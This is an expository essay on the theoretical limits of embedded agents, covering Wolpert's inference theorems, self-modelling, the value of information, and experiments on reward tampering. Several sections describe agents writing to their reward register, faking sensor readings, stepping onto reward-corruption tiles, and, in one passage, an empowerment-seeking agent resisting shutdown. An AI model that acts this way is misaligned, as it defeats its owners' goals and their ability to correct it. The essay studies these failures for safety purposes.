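Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts from what observing, predicting and remembering have in common. In each case, someone sets up a physical system to address a question, and the system ends in a state that counts as an answer. The model begins with a set of possible worlds. Each world *u* is the complete history of a universe, including everything the device does in it. An inference device consists of two functions of *u*:

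- X(*u*), the setup, which is how the device is configured in that world, including the question it is meant to answer
- Y(*u*), the conclusion, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and takes each value in at least one world

Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the world, such as the state of the floor. The device weakly infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, it has a setup *x* such that in every world where X(*u*) = *x*,

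Y(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and Y(*u*) = −1 otherwise

So for each question of the form "Is the floor in state γ?", some setup guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three worlds. Here it describes a robot and a floor, with an extra column for a question about the robot itself:

| World | Setup | Robot's answer | Floor | Correct answer to "Will the robot answer no?" |
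|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | Yes | Clean | No |
| *b* | 2 | No | Clean | Yes |
| *c* | 1 | No | Dirty | Yes |

In setup 1, the robot correctly answers "Is the floor clean?", because it says yes in world *a* and no in world *c*. In setup 2, it correctly answers "Is the floor dirty?", because this setup occurs only in world *b*, where the floor is clean and the robot says no. The robot therefore weakly infers the state of the floor. This standard is generous because any setup that always produces the right answer counts, even if it does so by accident.

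The robot fails even this standard on the question in the last column, which it gets wrong in all three worlds. The same is true of every device. To infer its own conclusion, a device would need a setup for the question "Is the conclusion −1?". In every world with that setup, the definition would require

Y(*u*) = −Y(*u*)

which is impossible, because Y is always 1 or −1.

In the early 1800s, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and every force, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Wolpert concludes that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. A second device could answer the question that the first gets wrong, but the two together form a larger device, which has its own question that it can't answer correctly. Giving the device the answer in advance doesn't help either. If an engineer writes "the correct answer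 is yes" into the robot's program, the robot makes that answer wrong by saying yes.

The proof uses only the definitions of the two functions. It does not rely on chaos, quantum randomness or the speed of light, so it holds even in a finite, deterministic universe. It also holds for a device that can compute things no ordinary computer can, because the device must still answer yes or no. The definitions do not involve time, so the limit also applies to observing the present and remembering the past.

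The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that the limit "always seemed pretty obvious" to him, though he thinks it useful to spell out the assumptions. Wolpert says the limit often doesn't matter in practice, because people usually want a device to infer particular things rather than everything. For any single fact with three or more possible values, some possible device can infer it.

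The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from making correct predictions about itself. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about someone's future can't account for the effect of that person learning it, noting that engineers routinely design controllers that allow for such effects. If the robot predicts that it will clean the kitchen at noon, and the prediction makes it more likely to do so, the prediction can still be correct.

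A device is also limited in which questions it can ask. Suppose a robot keeps track of which of 100 questions it is answering, and might answer any of them yes or no. There are then 200 combinations of question and answer. To ask about its own state in full, the robot would need a separate question for each combination, such as "Am I answering question 37 with a no?", but it has only 100. Wolpert proves that no device with a finite list of questions can ask everything about itself in this sense.

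### Two devices that try to infer each other

A computer in the hall might be able to predict the robot's answer even though the robot can't. But Wolpert proves that two devices can't both weakly infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other.

The robot and the computer cannot both do this. If they could, the robot would have a setup for the question "Will the computer answer yes?" that makes its answer match the computer's. The computer would have a setup for the question "Will the robot answer no?" that makes its answer the opposite of the robot's. Since the devices are distinguishable, some world contains both setups, and in that world the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

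In this framework, one computer at two different times counts as two devices. So if the robot's setup on Monday doesn't restrict its setup on Tuesday, it can't be guaranteed both to predict Tuesday's conclusion on Monday and to remember Monday's conclusion on Tuesday. This limit may not apply to a robot that configures its successor, because the two setups are then not independent.

Strong inference is a more demanding relation, in which one device can emulate another. For each setup of the second device, the first must be able to force that setup and correctly answer any question about the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable. If the robot and the computer could, the computer would have a setup *c* that made its answer the opposite of the robot's. The robot would have a setup that forced the computer into *c* and made the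 two answers the same, so in any world with this robot setup the answers would be both opposite and the same, which is a contradiction.

*Physical limits of inference* shows that two devices cannot each strongly infer all the others. Its abstract says that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, which is too broad if taken literally, because one device can strongly infer a second while the second strongly infers a third. Wolpert calls a device universal if it can strongly infer all the others and weakly infer every other fact under consideration. Because the same machine a moment later counts as another device, a physical machine could be universal only at a single moment.

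These theorems are about guarantees, and the limit on mutual inference is much weaker if the devices only have to be right most of the time. Suppose the robot and the computer each have an "agree" setup and an "oppose" setup, and their answers match only when both are set to agree. If both are set to agree 94% of the time and each of the other three combinations occurs 2% of the time, each device infers the other with an accuracy of about 0.98, where 1 means always right and 0 means right as often as wrong. Wolpert shows that the accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 1. But if the devices' setups are statistically independent and each device uses both of its setups equally often, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4.

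Using probabilistic inference doesn't help a device infer its own conclusion. Whether it says yes or no, it is always right about "Will I answer yes?" and always wrong about "Will I answer no?" If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score −1, its average accuracy is exactly 0.

### Whether an agent can hold a model of its world

In *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant argue less formally that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it. They reason that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include every detail of the agent, so the agent would have to fit a model as big as itself inside its own head.

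This is true of a full-size copy but not of a description. A program can contain a complete description of itself, as an English instruction can:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints exactly the same line. The line stores its text once and uses it twice, so it doesn't need endless copies inside copies.

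Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as follows: for any computable function *f* that turns every program into another program, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). If *f* turns any program into a route planner that can consult that program's text, the theorem guarantees a route planner that can consult its own text. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that Kleene's proof essentially constructs a self-reproducing program, before anyone had built a computer that could run one.

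A description of the whole world can also be short if the world is regular. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can be coloured in 2⁹ = 512 ways, so 512 bits can specify the rule for the cell's next colour. If every cell outside a square of 1,000 by 1,000 starts white, about a million more bits describe the starting pattern. An agent with ten million bits of memory could therefore store an exact model of an infinite grid that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but only be able to approximate their consequences.

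The size argument does apply to the world's present state. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) shows that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For a system without quantum effects, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Suppose the robot is just 10 bits of memory, and the rest of its world is a lamp that can be on or off whatever the memory contains. The memory has 1,024 possible states, but the memory and the lamp together have 2,048. Each memory state is compatible with both lamp states, so the robot can't tell all 2,048 apart.

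According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, a finite system can contain a correct description of itself that someone outside supplies (a "passive" description) and use it to simulate itself, but in general it can't obtain one by inspecting itself (an "active" description). *Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that no observer can observe its own state perfectly. Asking a more reliable observer doesn't solve the problem, because the first observer would still have to observe the reply.

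Even with an exact model, the robot may be unable to calculate its own future in time. If it predicts its answer by running its own program step by step, the simulated robot will start a simulation too, and the process will never finish. The robot needs a shortcut, which may not exist. No shortcut could help with the question "Will I answer no?" Even a robot with its full source code and an exact model of the universe gets this question wrong, because either answer makes the other one correct.

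Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example about a map of an unfinished road. If the builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else, no map of the route can be accurate. A forecast that gives only probabilities can avoid the contradiction, much as reflective oracles do.

### What an agent cannot bring about

Wolpert extends the same framework to control. A device semi-controls Γ if, for each value of Γ, it has a setup that forces Γ to take that value. For example, a robot that breaks a vase whenever it enters the hall, and leaves it whole by staying out, semi-controls whether the vase breaks, even if it doesn't know the vase exists.

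Full control also requires the device to answer questions about the result correctly. For each question about Γ and each possible answer *b*, the device must have a setup that guarantees

Y(*u*) = *f*(Γ(*u*)) = *b*

where *f*(Γ(*u*)) is the correct answer to the question. Any device that controls Γ therefore also weakly infers it, so the earlier limits apply here too. No device fully controls its own conclusion, and no two distinguishable devices fully control each other's conclusions.

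A robot can have partial control over its own conclusion, since a setup can easily force it to say "no". But if the question is "Will I answer no?", the setup can't also make that answer correct, because answering "no" makes the correct answer "yes".

Power over another device's setup has a different limit. Suppose the robot can force the computer in the hall into any of its setups, and the computer can do the same to the robot. Wolpert proves that their setups then can't vary independently, because each setup of one always occurs with one particular setup of the other.

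A simpler argument shows that any agent that makes a choice has some goal it cannot achieve. Suppose the robot has to turn left or right, and its goal is to choose the direction opposite to the one it chooses. Let *c* be 1 for left and −1 for right. The goal requires *c* = −*c*, which is false for both directions. Greater strength or better planning wouldn't help, because no possible world satisfies the goal.

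An agent can face a milder version of this problem without losing any useful power. Suppose an electrician wires a lamp to turn on when a robot chooses "off" and to turn off when the robot chooses "on". The robot can't make the lamp match its choice, but it can still have light or darkness whenever it wants by choosing the opposite word.

### Limits set by size

Finite size rules out many more things, including some that a larger agent could do easily. Lewandowski and colleagues study these limits in worlds that, like the Game of Life, can run any program and update every cell by the same local rule. The agent is an automaton with a finite internal state θ. When it receives an input *x*, it produces an output *y* and a new internal state θ′:

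*y* = π(*x*; θ)

θ′ = L(*x*; θ)

For a learning agent, θ contains the learned parameters, π selects the action and L is the learning rule.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of possible internal states limits an agent's capacity, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it can't produce. For example, a robot with 10 bits of internal state has 1,024 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't start its brush exactly once every 2,000 steps. It could count further by making marks on the floor, but then it would depend on nobody wiping them away.

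An embedded agent also has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of the world. And the world may take several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program, so the agent can miss events in between.

Predicting further ahead can require more information about the surroundings. In the Game of Life, a cell's colour one step from now depends on the 3 by 3 square of cells centred on it, and its colour *k* steps from now can depend on (2*k* + 1)² cells. For 100 steps, that is 40,401 cells. An agent with 10,000 bits of memory couldn't store all their colours separately, although it might be able to store a compressed description if they formed a regular pattern.

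Lewandowski and colleagues also ask how well a limited agent can keep adapting. They define a measure called interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and in the second term that program receives the past behaviour as input. An agent scores low if it repeats one action, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past is little help in predicting its future. To score high, an agent must behave in a complex way that can be predicted from its past.

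The highest interactivity an agent can reach provably rises with its capacity and can't exceed that capacity by more than a constant. An agent seeking interactivity also provably does worse if it stops learning. Some embedded agents may not need to keep learning, since a robot with a simple enough task might already do it perfectly.

In their experiments, the agent's only input was its own previous action. K cannot be computed, so the researchers instead measured how much better a predictor did when it kept learning than when they froze it. Deep networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and adding layers increased it considerably. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, did not sustain it and produced actions with no predictable structure. These agents controlled their inputs as completely as an agent with a delusion box does, but their capacity still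 limited what they could do.

### Why the reward register is still within reach

The robot therefore can't be sure of answering every question about its own later conclusions, and it can't adopt a policy that needs more internal states than its hardware can provide. Even an ideal agent can't choose a policy that has no name. A real agent may therefore be unable to predict itself as well as the theorem by Everitt and colleagues requires.

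None of these limits protects the robot's reward register. Suppose the register holds either 0 or 1 and the robot can write to it. The robot has full control of the register, by Wolpert's definition, if it has these four setups:

| Value the robot writes | Question | Robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the register hold 1? | Yes |
| 0 | Does the register hold 1? | No |
| 0 | Does the register hold 0? | Yes |
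| 1 | Does the register hold 0? | No |

Every answer is correct, and the robot can bring about either answer to each question. This creates no contradiction because the register's value depends on what the robot writes, not on how it answers.

An agent's limited size does little to prevent tampering either. Writing a single bit takes very little memory, and a robot can cover its camera without modelling the rest of the house. Such tampering is logically possible, though permissions or a locked casing might prevent it.

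Suppose the robot's designers offer a reward of 1 for correctly answering "Will you answer no?". The robot can't answer correctly, but it can still get the reward by writing a 1 into the register.

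## What added sensors and actuators change

A robot's body can change while its code stays the same, as when the robot plugs in a second camera or picks up a gripper, or its owner fits new parts. An ideal planner loses nothing by its own standards when it gains equipment it is free to ignore, but the same equipment can make a real robot worse at its job or give it a new way to reach its reward register.

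### Free information and spare actions

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free information before it acts. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea to unpublished notes Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

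Let P(*o*) be the probability of observing *o*, and let U(*a*, *o*) be the expected utility of action *a* if *o* is what the agent would observe. The two options are worth:

Choosing now: max_*a* Σₒ P(*o*) U(*a*, *o*)

Looking first: Σₒ P(*o*) max_*a* U(*a*, *o*)

Looking first can't be worth less than acting without looking, because the agent could take the same action whatever it saw. Looking first is worth more unless a single action is best for every possible observation.

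In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives the example of a race between two equally good horses. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet, which is worth $0. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. An accurate weather forecast lets a bettor back the horse favored by the weather, for an expected gain of 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

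Extra actions cannot lower the value of a robot's best plan, because all its old plans are still available. If its best plan is worth 0.6 and it gains an arm, it can leave the arm folded and follow the same plan, so the best plan now available is worth at least 0.6.

Good's proof assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would do better to skip the experiment. A robot faces a similar risk if a new camera's software also alters how the robot updates its beliefs.

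Neth argues that even a rational agent should not be certain that it will update correctly, and that this doubt can make it rational to refuse free information. Suppose the bettor might misunderstand the forecast and back the wrong horse, a bet with an expected value of 1/4 × $1 − 3/4 × $2 = −$1.25. If the probability of this mistake is *q*, the expected value of listening to the forecast is 0.25 − 1.5*q* dollars. The bettor should refuse to listen if *q* is more than 1/6.

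Other people's reactions can also make the guarantee fail. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which a reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she expected you to look out of the window, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. If you think each case equally likely, taking the white box without looking is worth $1. Looking would convince you that she had expected it, so you would take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your present beliefs. Extra actions can do similar harm. An owner who notices the robot's new arm might lock the kitchen, even if the robot never planned to use the arm there.

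### How new parts can make a robot worse at its job

Suppose a robot with no arm receives a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning, and its owner also values that work at 0.6. If the robot is given an arm that can reach its reward register, it can write a 1 there and stop cleaning. Its measured reward then rises from 0.6 to 1, as the argument about extra actions predicts, but the value to the owner falls to zero.

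Majha and colleagues' diagrams can show which new parts create this problem. If the reward function reads a new sensor, the robot has another input to fake. A sensor that the reward function ignores may still show the robot where the register is. New actions can also distract a learner from its task, as in Metoyer's experiments with an action that reset the agents' needs.

An agent can also use new abilities to pursue a badly chosen reward without tampering with anything. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a "proxy" reward that differed from the true objective. In a traffic simulation, they rounded the acceleration of the cars the agent controlled to a multiple of a step size. Smaller steps gave the agent finer control, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In an epidemic simulation, they gave the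 agent better information by testing more of the population. The proxy reward was again similar, but the true reward fell slightly because the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.

Greater ability doesn't always have this effect. In the video game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks generally manoeuvred better and survived longer, which also raised their scores.

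New sensors and actuators can also slow learning, even when the reward is correct. Suppose a robot has four sensors with four possible readings each, and can take four actions. A Q-learning table needs an entry for each action under each combination of readings, or up to 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 entries. With two more such sensors and four more actions, it needs up to 4⁶ × 8 = 32,768. An ideal planner could immediately identify any new parts that were useless, but a learner has to find them by trial and error.

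### What a second sensor can detect

Suppose a delusion box replaces every image from the robot's camera with a picture of a clean floor. The owner adds a dust sensor whose signal doesn't pass through the box. Each sensor is normally right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the floor is dirty half the time. If both sensors are working, they disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the camera always shows a clean floor, they disagree whenever the dust sensor reports dirt, which is half the time. Over 100 readings, the robot should expect about 18 disagreements if the camera is working and about 50 if the box is replacing its images.

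Suppose the readings from both sensors pass through the box. A program could make them look exactly like readings from two working sensors in a clean house. It could include the usual number of errors, since sensors that agreed every time might look suspicious. No comparison between the two sensors could then reveal the deception.

When two sensors conflict, an agent also can't tell from the conflict alone which one is wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, work out when an agent can settle such conflicts about its reward. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so it never receives evidence against the false reading in the shower. The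 researchers compare it with an agent that can also learn about the reward of one situation while in another, for example from a person's evaluation.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that its readings are corrupt in at most one of them:

| Agent | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible (state 1, state 2) |
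|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only about its present state | State 1 pays 0 | State 2 pays 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Learns about both states from each | State 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | State 1 pays 0, state 2 pays 1 | (0, 1) |

The second agent can rule out every alternative because each would require its readings to be wrong in both states. More generally, suppose readings are corrupt in at most *q* states. If the agent can move freely between states, it can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. If *q* is 2, five states are enough, because at least three correct readings will outnumber the two that may be corrupt. The proof shows that learning the rewards takes a finite time on average, but its upper limit on that time grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to travel between states.

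The guarantee depends on *q*, the limit on how many states can be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues point out that if every state might be corrupt, an agent can't distinguish honest readings from consistently wrong ones. Five cameras connected to one faulty processor would be no better than one, because a single fault could corrupt all five.

Detecting a false reading also doesn't make an agent ignore it. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that tries to maximise its true reward can use the extra observations to reduce its average loss per step to zero over time. An agent that maximises its observed reward would use the same knowledge to find the shower and stay there. Likewise, if the robot's reward comes only from its camera, it may learn from a dust sensor that the floor is filthy and still have no reason to clean it.

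The owner could instead give the reward only when both sensors register a clean floor. The robot would then have to fake two readings, which makes tampering more work but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose it takes an hour to rig each sensor permanently, and cleaning takes an hour every day. Rigging four sensors would save the robot time from the fifth day onwards.

### An environment that can change the agent

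Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent's sensors, actions and learning rule are not part of that state. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) extends the model so that the environment can alter all three.

In this model, an agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain". The brain takes in the reward, the sensor readings and the list of available actions, and returns an action and an updated brain. At each step, all the agents do this at once. The environment then changes in response to their actions. It may also add, remove or alter an agent's sensors, actions or brain, or create or destroy whole agents.

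A sensor can depend on the state of the world, any agent's reward and the agents themselves, so one robot's sensor could read another robot's learned values. Some designs that fit this description are impossible, such as Miles's example of two sensors that each report the other's output, which leaves both outputs undefined. There are no separate episodes, so damage can last indefinitely.

Miles also shows that a sensor can make learning easier if it replaces more complicated information. Suppose a robot works with ten others and has to learn which of them are hostile. Miles estimates that its table could need about a billion entries if it tracks which robot is in each of the eight squares around it. A sensor that detected whether a neighbour was hostile would let it discard the identities and learn much faster. The agents in Miles's example of a team of predators chasing prey gain nothing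 else from this information, because knowing who is hostile doesn't change what they should do.

### Trying a change on a clone

Miles proposes an algorithm called just-copy-it for deciding whether to accept a change. The agent uses ordinary Q-learning and avoids any action that would modify it. When it finds a modification it hasn't tested, it does the following:

1. It creates a clone that uses plain Q-learning, can't make further copies and takes the modification.
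2. It stands still for 1,000 steps and records the clone's reward.
3. It deletes the clone and compares the clone's average reward with its own average from before the trial.
4. It accepts the modification if the clone did better, and otherwise avoids it from then on.

Miles first tested this on a version of the whisky and gold problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In the original, a flask of whisky stands between an agent and the gold coin it has to reach. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it then acts at random most of the time. Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid the whisky because it values each action as though the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. The "ignorant" chess agent made a similar mistake when it assumed it would keep playing well after replacing its goal. Miles notes that SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually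 takes, does learn to walk around the flask.

In Miles's version, the whisky's effect is permanent. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with one to ten walls. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns a reward of 1 and returns to the start. Each run lasts 20,000 steps. Miles later added two more items: "java", which resets the exploration rate to 0.05, and "soap", which erases the agent's Q-table.

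| Items in the grid | Q-learning | Just-copy-it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisky | Drinks it and keeps acting mostly at random | Usually avoids it and earns much more |
| Whisky and java | Learns to drink the java and stay away from the whisky | Tests each item on a clone first |
| Whisky, java and soap | Keeps losing its memory and earns little | Learns to avoid the soap permanently |

Q-learning could recover from the whisky because the whisky changed only its exploration rate, leaving it with the table it needed to learn from what had happened. The soap destroyed the memory Q-learning needed to learn to avoid soap. Just-copy-it kept its memory because only the clone touched the soap.

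Just-copy-it also accepted several useful changes, including a lower exploration rate, longer "legs" that moved it two squares at a time, and a camera that let it see farther. It consistently refused another camera, which showed everything within several squares. That camera provided more information but made the Q-table too large for the clone to learn to use the camera within 1,000 steps.

With the original four sensors, many empty squares look identical, so the agent can apply what it learns in one to the others. The camera made the clone's task harder because many of these squares looked different, and the clone had to learn about each of those separately. Miles found that showing agents the entire grid made no significant difference to results in the main experiments, which suggests that the trial was too short, not that the camera was useless.

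*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes a version of the same problem in which the whisky replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one 90% of the time, instead of changing its exploration rate. In Miles's terms, this is closer to damaging the agent's actuators than its brain. An agent able to reset its own exploration rate could undo the original effect but not this one.

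Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the original problem to four language models as a grid of text characters, without training them on it or explaining the goal. The researchers had estimated the maximum score at about 45, and the models scored between 43.8 and 47.9, so they reached the gold efficiently. But a model can score well for an unexpected reason. In another gridworld, one of these models scored well on accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect.

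### Sorting files and running unknown programs

Miles's other test of just-copy-it is closer to the situation of a program on a real computer. The agent moves along a row of files and sorts their lines, while a simulated user keeps adding, changing and deleting files. For each file it sorts, it earns

lines corrected − (swaps used / 10)

If the agent corrects 100 lines with 300 swaps, it gets a reward of 70. With a method that needs only 80 swaps, it would get 92. The agent starts with bubble sort, which is slow. The files include three programs that it can run. One gives it a faster method (quicksort), one removes all its sorting methods, and one erases its Q-table. The agent can identify each program by a code but can't see what the program does.

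Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps. A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did well enough with bubble sort. A Q-learning agent that could run programs had to try them on itself, and it lost its ability to sort and ended up earning no reward. Just-copy-it could test programs safely, so it benefited from being able to run them. It ran the one that added quicksort and avoided the other two.

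### What a clone trial can miss

These experiments make just-copy-it's task much easier. In the whisky grid, special sensors detect whether a neighbouring square would modify it, so it only has to work out whether the change is good. Miles suggests that it could do without these sensors by treating everything unfamiliar as a possible modification. It would then need far more trials, and it could still miss a harmful change that looked familiar.

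A trial that is too short can lead the agent to accept a harmful change or reject a helpful one. In one run, just-copy-it drank the whisky because the clone that tested it happened to earn more. If a sober agent reaches the goal an average of 12 times in 1,000 steps and a drunk one 8 times, with the visits occurring at random, the drunk agent will do better in about one 1,000-step trial in six. With 10,000-step trials, this would happen only about once in 500 trials, but the agent would have to stand still for ten times as long. Miles proposes letting the agent watch until it is confident enough of the result, but even that would not catch a change that helps at first and does harm a million steps later.

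Any damage also has to be limited to the clone. Miles imagines a "bath bomb" that erases the memory of every nearby agent, including the one watching the trial.

Just-copy-it's most serious weakness against reward tampering is that it evaluates a change by the reward the clone receives. If a modification made the reward sensor always show the maximum, the clone would easily win the comparison and the agent would copy the modification. MCVL avoids this by using the agent's current values to evaluate what a copy does. The problem doesn't appear in Miles's experiments because the model assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the reward channel.

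The model also treats every sensor as indivisible. If a stone scratches the robot's camera, the environment has to remove the old camera and supply a slightly worse one, which the brain treats as entirely new. Miles says that the model can't properly represent a sensor that is also an actuator, except by hiding the details in the rules of the environment.

### A sensor that nobody installed

Physical parts can do things their designers never listed. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that evolved into a radio receiver. Layzell had connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm tried out different connections by testing a population of designs and combining the best ones to make the next generation. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal at that frequency.

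Random connections between transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs, the algorithm produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two-thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

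Other circuits in these experiments depended on equipment that was not supposed to be part of them. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell identify three conditions for a device to develop a new sensor in this way. It must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of influence. They argue that an ordinary simulation can't reproduce the process, because a programmer has to specify in advance how each part can respond to its surroundings.

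The algorithm selected the circuits that acted as radios because they scored well, and the score rewarded amplification. The experiment shows that a list of a machine's official sensors may be incomplete. This matters for redundancy, because two sensors that look independent may both respond to the same power supply or stray signal. It also matters for Lewandowski and colleagues' result that some embedded agents are equivalent to dualistic ones, because that result requires all outside influence to enter through the agent's input cells.

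### Embodiment as sensitivity

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines degrees of embodiment by this kind of openness to the world. In its terms, an agent is sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. A robot is sensitive to dust that scratches its camera lens, but not to a dark room that it only sees.

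By this definition, even an ordinary simulated learner is slightly embodied, because rewards from its environment change its policy. An agent that needs food to keep its eyesight sharp is more embodied, as is one that can grow or lose limbs. Living things are the most embodied, since the physical world can alter any part of them. Miles's whisky grid would fall in between. The whisky changes the agent's policy, and other items change its sensors and actions, but nothing can change the reward channel.

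Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest ways to build more sensitivity into simulations. A sensor could lose precision as damage accumulates, a motor could weaken or fail, and a tool could add new actions. In their view, an agent whose body and policy can change dramatically may be able to adapt to new conditions, but the same sensitivity also lets the world damage it, which they call vulnerability.

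They also argue that vulnerable agents should seek "empowerment", which means keeping many possible futures within their control, and that this could lead them to care for others. The argument draws on several earlier simulations. In one of them, however, agents that could sense a partner's needs did not help the partner unless those needs were also part of what drove the agents.

An agent that seeks empowerment would also treat new equipment differently than Good's ideal planner would. A robot whose only goal is a clean floor values an arm for the cleaning it makes possible and can otherwise leave it unused, but a robot that seeks control over its future has a reason to acquire the arm before it has any use for it, and to resist anyone who tries to take it away. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected.

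## What learning agents do when they can reach their own reward

The theorems about tampering describe ideal agents. Trained agents may behave differently, because training may never find the best policy.

### Planning agents in gridworlds

Early tests used planning agents, which are the closest to the theory. *AIXIjs* put an approximation of AIXI in a grid maze with a dispenser that sometimes gave a reward. One tile let the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent stepped on this tile, every later reward was about 10¹⁶, far more than the dispenser could give.

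The agent planned six steps ahead, so a tile seven steps away had no effect on its plans. It searched for the dispenser until the tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action earned the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

Majha and colleagues built more versions of the tile. Including the original, the tiles corrupted the reward signal, the reward function, the observation or the observation function. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. All of these agents knew the maze's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position, and chose their actions by calculating expected reward. The runs confirm what the theory predicts for such planners, but they are weak evidence about agents that learn by trial and error.

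### A reward with a fixed maximum

Metoyer studied trial-and-error learners in a setting where tampering can yield only a limited reward. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and has seven actions. Reaching the goal at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/640, and failing gives 0.

An agent that starts out acting at random rarely reaches the goal, so Metoyer added a second reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The needs add up to a total drive

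*D* = (explore)² + (grasp)² + (open)²

and the reward at each step is the amount by which *D* falls. At the start, *D*₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key immediately would reduce the need to grasp from 0.5 to 0 and pay about 0.25. If the needs grow and the agent relieves none of them, the reward is negative.

Over an episode of *T* steps, the rewards for relieving needs add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ (with *t* = *T*)

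All the terms in between cancel. The final drive can't be negative, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 from this reward. The cap also holds when later rewards are discounted. The terms then don't cancel exactly, but the total is still *D*₀ minus amounts that can't be negative.

Metoyer then turned the seventh action, which had done nothing, into a reset that sets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step yields the full 0.75. Because zero is one of the values *D* can take, the cap stays the same, and an agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75, however often it resets.

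An agent that solves the task can earn much more. If it presses the reset once and then reaches the goal in 17 more steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, it earns 0.75 immediately and about 0.97 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal reward is worth about 0.82 at the start, so the total is about 1.57, minus a little for needs that grow back. In all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, the best route of this kind was worth at least 1.46. The optimal policy tampers once or twice per episode but still solves the task.

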